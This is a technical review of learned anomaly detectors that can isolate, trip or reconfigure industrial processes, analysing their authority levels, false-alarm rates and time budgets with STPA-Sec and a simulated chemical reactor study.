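# Learned detectors with authority to isolate, trip or reconfigure industrial processes

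## From raising an alarm to acting on the plant

Factories, refineries, waterworks and power stations run on operational technology (OT), the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and run physical processes. Early OT was separate from other networks and used proprietary protocols. Companies have since connected much of it to office systems and the internet. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, links the growing need for security to this change. Plant equipment can stay in service for up to thirty years, so owners look for protection they can add to old machines without rebuilding them.

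A learned detector is one such addition, a program fitted to data that labels the state of a plant or its network as normal or abnormal. Engineers use it to spot cyberattacks and faults. In *SoK*, a review of 609 papers, Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023) count 130 new approaches to detecting attacks on industrial systems, learned and otherwise, in 2021 alone. Usually the detector monitors passively and alerts a person, who decides what to do. In some designs the detector helps to control the plant, and its label shuts a valve, cuts a network link or switches a controller to other inputs without a person deciding.

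### The control loop and the safety system

A control loop has three parts. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the level of water in a tank, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller, often a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC), compares the reading with a set point, the value the plant should hold, and calculates a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command. The water level changes, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Loops can also be nested, so that the result of one determines the set point of another.

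The operator supervises the control loop from a screen that displays the state of the process, and can change set points, adjust the controller's parameters or take over by hand. Some OT has no automatic loop. NIST describes a typical monitoring system as having no direct connection between sensors and actuators. For example, when a sensor reports a high temperature in a server room, staff in a control centre switch on a second air conditioner. A learned detector that only raises alarms also relies on staff to act.

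Many hazardous plants have a further layer, the safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or breakers, and it brings the process to a safe state when readings cross fixed limits. If the pressure in a vessel passes a set figure, the system shuts off the feed, whatever the ordinary controller is doing. Designers traditionally kept the safety system physically and logically separate from the control system so that a failure in the control system could not disable it, although some newer products let the two communicate or combine them in one device.

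Automatic authority to stop a plant is therefore an old idea. Engineers choose the limits of a safety instrumented system in advance, for a danger they have already identified, and certify the result, whereas a learned detector's decision boundary is fitted to recorded data.

### How a learned detector decides

Most detectors of this kind predict the plant's normal behaviour and measure how far the plant departs from it. If *x* is a reading and *p* is the detector's prediction for it, the deviation is *d* = |*x* − *p*|, and the detector labels the state abnormal when *d* exceeds a threshold *T*.

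The simplest version, which hardly predicts at all, is MinMax, the introductory example in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024). MinMax records the lowest and highest value of each sensor during normal operation, widens that range by an adjustable margin, and raises an alarm whenever a reading falls outside it. Suppose a boiler stayed between 60 and 80 degrees during the recording and the engineer allows a margin of two degrees. MinMax would miss an attacker who holds the boiler at 81 degrees but would raise an alarm if the temperature rose harmlessly to 83.

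Other detectors learn how readings relate to each other. Lamberts and colleagues describe one method that searches normal data for rules that always hold, such as "if the inlet valve is open, the tank is below its maximum level". An open inlet valve on a full tank breaks this rule, even if each reading looks normal by itself.

A second family of detectors learns from examples of attacks as well as normal operation. These detectors score very well in the laboratory, but they need many attack examples. Wolsing and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on traffic from a miniature gas pipeline. It found 98.7% of the malicious packets in the test data when trained with about 48,000 attack samples, but only about 44% when trained with 5,000. Plant owners cannot attack a working refinery thousands of times to collect training data, so detectors that need only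 normal data are more practical.

Without attack samples, engineers have little to base those detectors' alarm threshold on. Lowering the threshold catches attacks that cause smaller deviations, but it also produces more false alarms. No setting eliminates both missed attacks and false alarms as long as some attacks deviate less from normal than some harmless disturbances do. Normal behavior also changes as components age. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), advice from nine government agencies, lists this drift among the risks of AI in plants.

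A detector that gives one verdict a second gives 86,400 a day. If it wrongly flags one normal second in ten thousand, it raises about nine false alarms a day. These can be a nuisance or a danger, depending on what happens after the alarm.

### Isolating, tripping and reconfiguring

A protective action is any action taken on the plant or its network to prevent harm. Three kinds recur in designs that connect a detector to the plant.

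To *isolate* is to cut off a device, a network segment or a flow of messages from the rest of the system. If a maintenance laptop starts sending commands to a PLC that it has never contacted before, a network switch can block the laptop's port while the process keeps running.

To *trip* is to automatically stop equipment or a process, or to automatically open a breaker. For example, when a pump's motor begins to vibrate far outside its usual pattern, the breaker that feeds it opens.

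To *reconfigure* is to keep the process running in a changed way. If the level sensor on a tank appears to be sending false values, the controller can instead estimate the level from the flow into and out of the tank. Switching to other settings or a backup controller can also keep the process running.

All of these actions can disrupt the process when nothing is wrong. Many industrial processes run continuously, and NIST points out that owners often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. Restarting a component, a routine fix in office IT, is usually unacceptable. Lamberts and colleagues call a network detector coupled to an automatic reaction an "intrusion prevention system" and warn that, in a plant, simply blocking suspicious traffic may do more harm than the suspected attack.

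### Five levels of authority

Detection and prevention are rather coarse categories, because many designs fall between a warning on a screen and a program that can act without restriction. A scale of five authority levels better captures what matters, which is how much the detector may do by itself. In the table, a learned detector guards the water tank, and the protective action is closing the inlet valve.

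| Authority level | What the detector does when it labels the tank's state abnormal | What stands between a false alarm and the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Shows an alarm on the operator's screen | An operator, who investigates and chooses a response |
| Recommend | Shows the alarm and advises closing the valve | An operator, who has to issue the command |
| Act after approval | Prepares the command and sends it once the operator confirms | An operator's confirmation |
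| Act within fixed limits | Closes the valve at once if the limiting logic allows it | Rules such as "for ten minutes at most, and only while the tank is more than half full" |
| Act freely | Closes the valve, or takes any other action within its reach, at once | Nothing |

The detector with nine false alarms a day runs the same program, with the same error rate, at the first level and the fifth. At the first level, an operator looks at the tank nine times a day and goes back to work, but at the fifth, the detector closes the valve nine times a day.

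At the fourth level the valve may also close nine times, since no person checks the alarm there either. Limiting logic consists of simple, non-learned rules that determine whether the requested action may go ahead. In this example the rules cannot distinguish a false alarm from a true one, so they cap both the damage from a false alarm and the benefit of a true one.

The second level, "recommend", already exists in ordinary plant management. In *Cybersafety Analysis of Industrial Control Systems*, Khan and Madnick (2020) studied a chiller plant, which makes cold water for air conditioning. An outside contractor's software combines plant data with weather, market and fuel-price data and recommends efficient operating points. The software does not detect attacks, but it has the same authority as a detector at this level.

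Speed is a good reason to give a detector more authority. NIST calls human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations, but acknowledges in the same guide that people may be unable to meet the timing requirements of some processes, so automatic controllers may be necessary. The time available for a decision (the time budget) varies by process, and an operator's confirmation uses some of it.

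### STPA-Sec, a method for analysing control

Once a program can act, its accuracy is not enough to judge it by, because the same command may be right in one state of the plant and disastrous in another. STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson presented at a computer security conference, is a hazard analysis built around that problem. In *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013), they proposed that security teams start from the losses they want to prevent and the system structure that allows them, rather than from a catalogue of threats.

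The method extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson had developed for safety. Older techniques mostly look for parts that might fail, but STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines on landing, which it detected through very sensitive sensors in the legs. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, as anyone familiar with the hardware would have expected, but the software requirements did not mention them. The software registered the signals as a landing and, because it had the authority to stop the engines, cut them 40 metres above the surface, although nothing had broken.

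The analysis begins with *losses*, meaning anything the people responsible for the system find unacceptable. For a chemical reactor, Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* lists economic loss and deaths from toxic exposure.

The tutorial next identifies *hazards*, which are system states that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. It lists two for the reactor: a release of the toxic chemical and an inability to produce the product. The second is easy to overlook, but it matters a great deal for detectors that can trip a plant. If lost production counts as a loss, an unnecessary stop is itself a hazard and cannot be assumed to be the safe choice.

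The analyst then draws the *control structure*, a diagram of the controllers, the actions they can take and the feedback they receive. It includes people and organisations. For the chiller plant, Khan and Madnick place regulators and company leadership at the top, followed by plant management, engineers and operators, with the PLCs near the bottom.

The fourth step looks for *unsafe control actions*. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a control action can lead to a hazard, and they illustrate them with the automatic brakes of an airliner:

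- The controller does not provide the action when the situation needs it: the brakes stay off after landing.
- It provides the action when it should not: the brakes come on during a normal takeoff.
- It provides the action too early, too late or in the wrong order: braking starts too long after touchdown.
- It stops the action too soon or continues it too long: the brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed.

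Each entry in an STPA list of unsafe control actions has to name the situation that makes the action unsafe, because designers would not have included an action that was always unsafe. An action stays on the list even if a safeguard already exists, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard may fail too.

The last step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur, or why a correct one would not take effect. A sensor may fail, a reading may arrive late, or a command may never reach the valve. The security version keeps the same losses, diagram and four questions, but the analyst also asks how an adversary could cause each scenario, such as by forging a reading, delaying it, blocking a command or planting a flaw in the controller's logic. For example, a brake controller that receives a wheel speed of zero may withhold the brakes whether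 the sensor is faulty or someone has forged the signal.

### The detector's place in the diagram

In a control structure, commands run downward, feedback runs upward, and each controller has authority over what lies beneath it. A passive detector takes readings from the process and sends a label up to the operator. Because it sends no commands downward, it counts as feedback, however strongly people react to it. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a high-temperature signal that leads a controller to turn on a fan. The signal triggers the response, but the controller controls the fan. Similarly, a false alarm from a passive detector counts in the analysis as a possible reason for an operator's unsafe action.

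If the detector can also close the valve, it becomes a controller, and the STPA diagram shows its commands as a downward arrow. Every controller in STPA has a process model, which is its representation of the plant, and a control algorithm, which uses that model to select actions. For a detector that can act, the process model is what it has learned about normal behaviour and its current estimate of the plant's state. The control algorithm is the threshold plus the rule that turns an "abnormal" label into a command.

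Engineers can usually write down the process model of a conventional controller. For the chiller, Khan and Madnick use eight variables, such as water temperature (below, at or above the set point) and motor speed (within or outside limits). MinMax's model is just as easy to read because it is a pair of numbers for each sensor. A neural network's model consists of thousands or millions of fitted parameters, and an analyst learns about it mainly by testing.

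The levels in between fit the same scheme. A recommendation is still feedback. At the third level, the operator's confirmation is itself a control action, and the detector's command is sent only after the operator confirms it. At the fourth, the limiting logic sits between the detector and the valve. An analyst who shows an acting detector only as feedback in the diagram will skip it when looking for unsafe control actions, but Leveson and Thomas expect the search for loss scenarios to find the same problems in the form of missing or delayed feedback.

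Drawing a diagram of the control structure can expose conflicting commands and missing feedback early. A valve may already take commands from a PLC, an operator and a safety instrumented system. The detector adds a fourth source, whose commands may contradict the others with no rule to settle the conflict. A controller may also lack the feedback it needs to choose safely. For example, a detector that reads only network traffic can have the authority to cut the link to a pumping station without receiving any measurement of the water level there.

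## A simulated chemical reactor whose detector replaces sensor readings

A detector can steer a plant without sending commands to a valve, by changing the readings that the controller acts on. In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011), Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues built such a detector for a simulated chemical reactor. When it raises an alarm about a sensor, the controller receives the detector's predictions instead of that sensor's readings. This reconfiguration needs no operator's approval, and no logic limits it. Cárdenas and colleagues knew of no earlier control system that reconfigured itself after detecting an attack. They also measured how their response affected the reactor when the alarm was false.

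### The reactor and its critical sensor

The reactor is a simplified version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation that control engineers use as a standard test case. Two gases, A and C, react in a vessel of 122 cubic metres to form a liquid product, and a purge valve lets vapour out. The reactor normally runs at 2,700 kilopascals (kPa), about 27 times atmospheric pressure. The vessel may be damaged or explode above 3,000 kPa. The operator still has a reason to run close to that limit, because purging wastes gas that could have become product.

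The three sensors that matter for the experiment measure the production rate, the pressure and the share of A in the purged vapour. Cárdenas and colleagues first forged the readings of one sensor at a time, without any detector, and found that only forged pressure readings could make the reactor unsafe. If the reported pressure is very low, the controller closes the purge valve to raise it, and the real pressure rises. In their attacks, the pressure took at least ten hours to become dangerous. Blocking the sensors' messages did little harm, since the controller kept using the last value it had received. In 20 runs with a 20-hour blockage, the pressure never exceeded 2,900 kPa.

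### The running sum

The detector repeats three steps for each sensor:

1. A linear model predicts the reading. It updates its estimate of the reactor's state, *x*, from the commands to the valves, *u*, using *x*(*k* + 1) = *Ax*(*k*) + *Bu*(*k*), and converts the estimate into a predicted reading, *ŷ*(*k*) = *Cx*(*k*). The index *k* counts time steps, and *A*, *B* and *C* are fixed matrices that describe how the reactor responds.
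2. The detector compares the prediction with the received reading, *y*(*k*), and adds the error to a running sum, less a small allowance *b*: *S*(*k*) = max(0, *S*(*k* − 1) + |*y*(*k*) − *ŷ*(*k*)| − *b*).
3. If *S*(*k*) exceeds a threshold *τ*, the detector raises an alarm and the controller receives *ŷ*(*k*). Otherwise the controller receives *y*(*k*).

The allowance stops the sum from growing during normal operation. To set it, Cárdenas and colleagues simulated 10,000 attack-free runs of 40 hours each and chose a value just above the average prediction error. For the pressure sensor, this value was 4.1 kPa. A 3 kPa error therefore lowers the sum, though never below zero. A 10 kPa error raises it by 5.9 at every step while the error lasts, so the detector can catch small deviations that testing each reading separately would miss.

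Larger deviations trigger the alarm sooner. If an attacker halves a reading of 2,700 kPa, the sum grows by about 1,346 per step and passes the threshold of 10,000 at the eighth step. A reading that is 10% too low adds about 266 per step and takes 38 steps to pass the threshold.

In the simulations, raising the threshold reduced false alarms exponentially, while the time to detect an attack grew only in proportion to the threshold. This trade-off suits a slow reactor, so Cárdenas and colleagues set the thresholds high and accepted detection times of up to a couple of hours.

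An attacker who knows the model and the threshold can avoid the alarm, so the response never starts. To stay hidden for *n* steps with a constant shift, the attacker must keep it to *τ*/*n* + *b*, which is about 54 kPa on the pressure reading over 200 steps. The most successful hidden attacks began with a tiny shift and increased it towards the end, but at the chosen thresholds even these left the reactor in a safe state. The detector's limit on hidden shifts and the reactor's slow response protected it in those runs, not the replacement of readings.

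### The response under attack

In the main test of the response, Cárdenas and colleagues halved the pressure reading. Without the response, the real pressure reached 3,000 kPa at hour 23.2. With it, the detector caught the attack at hour 10.7, the controller switched to predicted pressures, and the reactor stayed safe. They obtained similar results for every attack the detector could catch.

If this attack began at hour 10, as others in the paper did, the detector used about 40 minutes of the roughly 13 hours available. An operator could probably have dealt with the alarm in the remaining time, and Cárdenas and colleagues point out that slow processes may give staff enough time to notice and act. The experiment shows that the response works, but not that this reactor needs a detector with authority to act by itself.

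### The response to false alarms

Replacing a correct reading is potentially an unsafe control action, because the controller no longer receives the real pressure. Cárdenas and colleagues ran the simulated reactor 1,000 times, for 40 hours each, without any attack. The chosen thresholds produced no false alarms to study, so they cut all three to a tenth of their values and repeated the runs.

| Thresholds and sensor that raised the alarm | False alarms | Average pressure (kPa) | Highest pressure (kPa) |
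|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen thresholds, any sensor | 0 | 2,700.4 | 2,757 |
| One tenth, production rate | 61 | 2,710 | 2,779 |
| One tenth, pressure | 106 | 2,705 | 2,794 |
| One tenth, share of A in the purge | 53 | 2,706 | 2,776 |

Cárdenas and colleagues give the highest pressure under the response as 2,779 kPa in their text but 2,794 kPa in their table. The difference does not affect their conclusion, since even the higher figure is 206 kPa below the limit. At the lowered thresholds, the pressure sensor still raised a false alarm only about once in 16 days of simulated operation.

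These results are encouraging, but they cover only mild false alarms. The reactor was running normally, close to the conditions for which the model holds, so the predictions were nearly as good as the readings they replaced. A false alarm during a real disturbance would be harder to handle. The detector would replace accurate readings with predictions that might miss the disturbance, because the model's only inputs are the valve commands.

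Such alarms are plausible. *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017) uses the full Tennessee Eastman process, which has 41 measured variables, to compare a natural loss of one feed with an attack on the valve that controls it. The flow readings look almost identical, and in both cases the plant shuts down after 17 hours and 43 minutes because a liquid level has fallen too low. The flow sensor is correct both times, so a detector that replaced its readings with predictions of normal flow would hide the problem from the controller.

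### Why the result does not carry over directly

Cárdenas and colleagues derived the reactor's model by linearising the simulation's known equations around the steady state, rather than learning it from data. They used recorded runs only to set the allowances and thresholds. They acknowledge that few plants have such equations. For most industrial processes, a detailed physical model would be too expensive or difficult to develop, so engineers would fit a model to plant data instead.

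The reactor's control system is also unusually robust. Its designer had checked that it could withstand a range of faults, and no single control loop has access to all the sensors or all the valves. Cárdenas and colleagues warn that large control systems often lack this resilience. They describe the automatic response as a temporary measure until a person investigates, and advise anyone deploying one to consider how long that will take and the consequences of a false alarm.

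In *PLC Memory Attack Detection and Response in a Clean Water Supply System*, Robles-Durazno, Moradpoor and colleagues argue that the 2011 design's response is ineffective when the alarm is false, and that nobody had shown the design to work on a real controller. The first criticism is hard to reconcile with the false-alarm runs, in which the pressure stayed well within the safe range, but the second is fair. Their own system runs inside a modern Siemens PLC on a small water rig, so it needs no separate module that an attacker could tamper with. The attacks overwrite the memory where the PLC stores its sensor readings. One response is to read the sensor directly from its analogue channel, which gives the controller a real measurement instead of an estimate. A later section describes a gas turbine that keeps running on estimated readings.

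### Processes that leave only minutes

Some processes become dangerous much faster than the reactor does. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments on a room-sized water treatment plant. One stage pumps hydrochloric acid into the water whenever its pH rises above 7.05. If an attacker forges a high pH reading, the pump keeps adding acid, and water below pH 5 damages the plant's membranes and pipes.

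Urbina and colleagues tested how far an attacker who knew the detector could push the pH without raising an alarm. Against a linear model fitted to plant data, the attacker needed less than three minutes to get below pH 5. The best of their fitted nonlinear models extended this to more than five minutes. A better model can gain time when a linear one describes the process poorly, but the time available is still a tiny fraction of that in the reactor. Cárdenas and colleagues allowed operators a couple of hours to respond, which would be far too long here.

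False alarms were also more frequent in this plant. Urbina and colleagues found that a running-sum detector for a water tank at another stage could prevent a hidden attacker from spilling water if the operator accepted a false alarm about every 170 minutes. They considered that rate tolerable for an alarm. They did not connect the detector to a response. If each alarm replaced a reading with an estimate, false alarms would make the controller switch to estimates more than eight times a day.

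### Identifying the false sensor and the start of the attack

Replacing readings helps only if the detector identifies the right sensor. The detector keeps a separate running sum for each sensor in the reactor, but readings in a plant are often linked, and a forged value can make a healthy sensor look wrong. Cómbita, Cárdenas and Quijano (2019), in *Mitigating Sensor Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems*, found this problem in a simulation of three connected water tanks, using a model fitted to data.

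Cómbita and colleagues' system has two estimators, and each ignores one of the two level sensors. When an attacker forges the first sensor's readings, the estimator that ignores that sensor remains accurate. The other uses the forged value, so it calculates a wrong level for the second tank and flags the second sensor too. They measured the harm by adding up the gap between each tank's level and its set point. In one attack, a conventional correction reduced this error from 6.79 to 4.36 in the attacked tank but raised it from 2.85 to 3.80 in the healthy tank. Adding logic that assumes only one sensor is under attack at a time reduced the errors to 4.26 and 2.83. However, an attacker who forges both sensors' readings would violate that assumption.

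Ignoring every sensor after an attack can also be dangerous. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) describes an earlier recovery method that cut a drone off from all its sensors after an attack on two of them. The drone made an aggressive manoeuvre and climbed to 18 metres, far from its intended path. The paper argues for replacing only the sensors under attack. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) similarly disables only suspect sensors. Its algorithm estimates the probability that each sensor is under attack and updates the estimate as alerts arrive. If the estimate for a sensor is inconclusive, the algorithm probes further before deciding.

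The start time of the attack also matters. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, surveyed 30 papers on returning machines and plants to a safe state, and concluded that researchers had paid too little attention to when attacks begin. An alarm indicates that a sensor's readings are false now, but the forgery may have begun much earlier. An estimator that works from recent readings may then start from forged data and drive the plant into an unsafe state. The reactor's linear model largely avoids this danger because its equations use commands and no readings. But this also means that accurate readings cannot correct the model, so its errors may grow the longer the controller relies on it.

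### Learned models as substitutes for sensors

Several later designs replace the reactor's equations with models fitted to data. In *Safe Control of Networked Chemical Process Plants Under Cyber-Attacks*, the controller switches to the output of a model that engineers fitted before the attack. In *Post Cyber-Attack Secure State Reconstruction for Nonlinear Processes Using Machine Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) use machine learning to reconstruct a chemical plant's true state from the falsified readings. Like the 2011 response, their method is meant to keep the process stable only until staff can reinstall reliable sensors.

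Lu and colleagues also describe a design in which two neural networks train against each other on a vehicle's battery system. One learns to generate realistic readings and the other to recognise unrealistic ones. In operation, the second serves as the detector and the first supplies the replacement readings. Learned models spare engineers from having to write down the physics, but they need a lot of data from normal operation and can overfit it. Lu and colleagues add that recovery methods with known equations are usually guaranteed to return the system to its target state, whereas methods without them usually are not.

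*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) reports on six types of learned model that estimate one quantity from other sensors' readings. Across nine datasets from six fields, including industrial processes, the models were widely fragile when their input sensors failed in realistic ways. Models built from many small decision trees were comparatively robust, but the rankings changed so much between fields that a plant owner could not safely choose a model based on results from another field. *TRACER* (2026), on adaptive cruise control, raises the concern that a recovery program trained mainly on normal driving may perform poorly on inputs corrupted by an attack, because they differ from its training data.

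False alarms can still do little harm when the learned substitute is accurate. *Chameleon* (2026) replaces a compromised part of a robotic vehicle's software with a learned imitation that reproduces, on average, 96% of the variation in the original's output. An unnecessary replacement made the vehicle slightly less precise but did not end its mission. This agrees with the reactor's false-alarm runs, although Chameleon's detector checks how the software executes rather than looking for unusual sensor readings.

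According to Lu and colleagues, all the recovery papers they surveyed assume that the recovery module is secure and works as designed. In the reactor, that module sits between all three sensors and the controllers. An attacker who took it over could forge every reading at once without compromising any sensors.

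## The timing and wrong-action hazards that STPA-Sec finds

The detector in the 2011 reactor could only replace a reading with a prediction. Suppose the owner installs a learned version that keeps the running sum but gets its predictions from a neural network trained on recorded runs. It may take three protective actions without an operator's approval: replace a sensor's reading with an estimate, isolate a controller by cutting its network link, or trip the reactor by closing both feed valves and opening the purge valve. The plant also has a safety instrumented system that trips the reactor shortly before the pressure reaches 3,000 kPa.

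No published STPA-Sec study appears to cover a learned detector with such authority over an industrial process. The analysis below is therefore original, but it draws on studies of power plants, chillers and self-adaptive software.

### Related studies

Young and Leveson introduced STPA-Sec without a detailed industrial example, and Khan and Madnick found none in the literature. Their paper *Cybersafety* applies a version of the method to the gas-turbine generator and electrical network of an industrial facility, and their chiller study uses the same version. *Application of STPA-SafeSec for a cyber-attack impact analysis of NPPs* (Shin, Choi and colleagues, 2021) uses a variant that adds the physical components to the diagram. Its test bed reproduces the part of a nuclear power plant that condenses used steam back into water. In all three studies, the automatic controllers follow rules that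 engineers wrote.

Most analyses of learned systems concern machines that move. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers on cars, ships, drones, robots, cranes and a smart television, but lists no process plant. *SAMD* (2026) applies STPA-Sec to medical devices with learned components to identify ways an attacker could feed them false data.

The closest template is *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023). In a self-adaptive system, a managing program monitors a working system and changes it when conditions change, much as the reactor's detector would. Diemert and Weber analysed a water heater, a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle, but considered accidents rather than attacks.

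### Losses and hazards

The losses to prevent are death or injury, damage to the reactor, and lost production. Three hazards can lead to them:

- Overpressure: the pressure in the vessel exceeds 3,000 kPa.
- Needless stop: the reactor stops, or cannot produce, when nothing requires it.
- Lost supervision: the reactor runs while the operator cannot see its state or command it.

Shin and colleagues give needless stops even more weight. The only loss in their analysis is an emergency shutdown of the nuclear plant during normal operation. They also considered a failure of the control rods to move when needed, but the condensate system cannot cause that. They require that countermeasures not affect the plant's availability, and they choose monitoring, access control and encryption, none of which stops the plant. The reactor's owner cannot follow this rule and also let a detector trip the reactor,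 so the owner has to weigh overpressure against needless stops.

### The control structure with and without authority

Four automatic loops run the reactor. Three of them use the first feed valve to hold the production rate, the purge valve to hold the pressure, and the second feed valve to hold the share of gas A in the purged vapour. If the purge valve reaches the end of its range, the fourth loop uses the first feed valve to control the pressure. The operator supervises the loops, and engineers and managers supervise the operator. The safety instrumented system works alongside the loops and commands the same valves.

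A passive detector adds only feedback to this diagram, but a detector with authority also has three downward arrows: to the controllers' inputs, where its estimates replace readings; to the network switch that can isolate a controller; and to the feed and purge valves. The operator can no longer just ignore the detector's mistakes, so the diagram needs an arrow from the operator to the detector for cancelling its actions. The detector also needs feedback from the switch and the valves, or it has no record of whether its commands took effect. The engineers who choose its training data and thresholds control it too. A team that only connects an existing monitor's output to a valve could easily forget all of these arrows.

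The first feed valve now takes commands from five sources: two automatic loops, the operator, the safety system and the detector.

### The unsafe control actions

The table applies STPA's four questions to each of the detector's actions, with the resulting hazard in brackets. It is not exhaustive. Diemert and Weber found eight unsafe control actions for their water heater, which has only one hazard.

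| Action | Missing when needed | Taken when it should not be | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a reading | An attacker forges the pressure reading and the controller keeps using it (overpressure) | The reading is accurate and shows a real disturbance that the estimate misses (overpressure) | Estimates begin when the pressure is already too high for the controller to correct in time (overpressure) | Too soon: sensor readings return while the attacker is still forging them. Too long: the estimates drift from the real pressure (overpressure in both cases) |
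| Isolate a controller | An attacker keeps sending commands through the controller (overpressure) | The same link carries the operator's view of the reactor (lost supervision) | The detector cuts the link before a backup controller has taken over (overpressure) | Too soon: the controller reconnects before staff have removed the attacker's program (overpressure). Too long: nobody can change its set points after the threat has gone (lost supervision) |
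| Trip the reactor | The pressure is nearing the limit and the controllers cannot lower it (overpressure) | The reactor is healthy, or is going through a normal start-up (needless stop) | The trip comes too late for the pressure to stop rising below the limit (overpressure) | Too soon: the valves return to normal control while the attacker can still command them (overpressure). Too long: the reactor stays down after staff have removed the cause (needless stop) |

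Isolating a controller cuts off the operator's view of the process if the operator and the attacker reach the controller over the same link. The controller may keep running on its last set points while the operator's screen shows old values or none. Old values are worse than none, because a pressure reading frozen at 2,700 kPa looks like a steady process. When Cárdenas and colleagues blocked sensor messages for 20 hours, holding the last value did little harm, but those runs included no other problem that an operator would have had to correct.

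A trip during start-up is harmful because of its timing. Khan and Madnick list three hazards of this kind for the chiller. For example, raising the compressor's speed is routine once the lubricating oil has reached the right temperature and pressure, but raising it earlier can destroy the compressor within minutes. In the reactor, readings during start-up are far from their steady values, so a detector trained on steady production could easily label them abnormal. Staff would then have to restart the reactor, which would take it back through the conditions that caused the false trip.

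The running sum makes it hard to decide when the controller should stop using estimates. A reading at half the real pressure adds about 1,346 to the sum at every step, but an accurate reading subtracts at most 4.1. Each hour of attack after the alarm therefore takes at least 328 hours (almost two weeks) of accurate readings to undo, unless someone resets the sum. The controller uses estimates for all of that time. If the estimate falls another 10 kPa below the real pressure each hour, the real pressure reaches 3,000 kPa after 30 hours, because the controller holds the *estimated* pressure at 2,700 kPa.

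Resetting the sum as soon as readings look accurate again would prevent this, but an attacker could exploit the reset by sending accurate readings until normal control returns and then forging them again. With the sum back at zero, the attacker can halve the reading for seven steps before the eighth raises an alarm, which gives roughly 40 minutes of false readings each time. If the periods of accurate readings are shorter than the reactor's recovery time, the pressure could rise a little further with each round.

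### The time budget

A protective action prevents harm only if

detection + decision + actuation + process response < time to harm.

Detection time runs from the start of the attack to the alarm, and decision time runs from the alarm to the command. Actuation time is how long the valve or switch takes to carry out the command. Process response time is how long the pressure then takes to stop rising. The time to harm runs from the start of the attack to the moment the pressure would reach 3,000 kPa without any action.

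In the test with the halved pressure reading, the reactor reached its limit at hour 23.2, which is 13.2 hours after the attack if it began at hour 10. Detection took 0.7 hours, so

decision + actuation + process response < 12.5 hours.

If an operator takes the couple of hours that Cárdenas and colleagues allowed, about 10.5 hours remain for the valves and the process to respond. Even with the least favourable times they mention (ten hours to harm and two for detection), six hours remain after an operator takes two, so the need for speed does not justify letting a detector trip this reactor without approval.

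The inequality also gives the latest useful moment to act. If the valves need a minute and the pressure needs an hour to stop rising, the command must go out by about hour 22.2. A detector that trips the reactor at hour 23 has correctly identified the attack, but too late to keep the pressure below the limit.

Each action needs its own time budget. A trip lowers the pressure directly, whereas replacing a reading lowers it only once the controller responds by opening the purge valve. Isolating a controller stops further harmful commands but does not lower the pressure, so it has to happen early or together with another action.

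An attacker can try to lengthen any term on the left-hand side. Smaller false shifts take longer to detect, although they usually also do harm more slowly. An attack while operators are changing shifts may delay their decision, and flooding the network may delay the command to the valve. The budget has to hold under these conditions as well as in an average test run.

Other equipment leaves far less time. In their study of the gas-turbine plant, Khan and Madnick examined the voltage regulator, which controls the current that magnetises the generator's rotor. With no load, a generator can typically withstand full magnetising current for only 12 seconds before its iron core overheats and is damaged. No operator can reliably investigate an alarm in that time. Khan and Madnick propose a protective relay costing about $6,000, which trips when the ratio of voltage to frequency exceeds a fixed limit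 and could save a generator worth about $11 million. Such short time limits call for automatic action, but not necessarily by a learned detector.

### How many trips would be real

A detector that makes one decision a second makes about 31.5 million a year. With a false-positive rate of one in a million, it produces

31.5 million × 0.000001 = 31.5 false positives a year.

Assume one attack every ten years and a 95% chance of detecting it. The detector then produces 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 true positives a year. The share of positives that are real is

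0.095 / (0.095 + 31.5) ≈ 0.3%,

or about one in 333. If every positive trips the reactor and each trip costs 12 hours of production, false trips cost about 16 days a year.

Catching more attacks hardly raises the share of positives that are real, which is about 0.3% even for a detector that catches every attack. For half of all positives to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about three in a billion.

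This calculation treats every false positive as a separate trip. But false positives tend to come in clusters, because successive decisions use nearly the same readings and a disturbance that makes one second look abnormal will probably affect the next. Once the reactor has tripped, further positives in the same cluster don't cause another trip. The next table keeps the total at 31.5 false positives a year and assumes that each real attack also causes only one trip.

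| Length of each cluster | False trips a year | Share of trips that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second (no clustering) | 31.5 | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 3.2 | 3% |
| 1 minute | 0.53 | 15% |
| 5 minutes | 0.11 | 47% |

Clustering can therefore make the same error rate much more tolerable, but the clusters are unlikely to be spread evenly over the year. If the reactor spends 1% of its time starting up and all the errors occur then, an average error rate of one in a million means a rate of one in ten thousand during start-up. The detector then produces more than eight false positives per day of start-up, the phase when a trip may be most disruptive.

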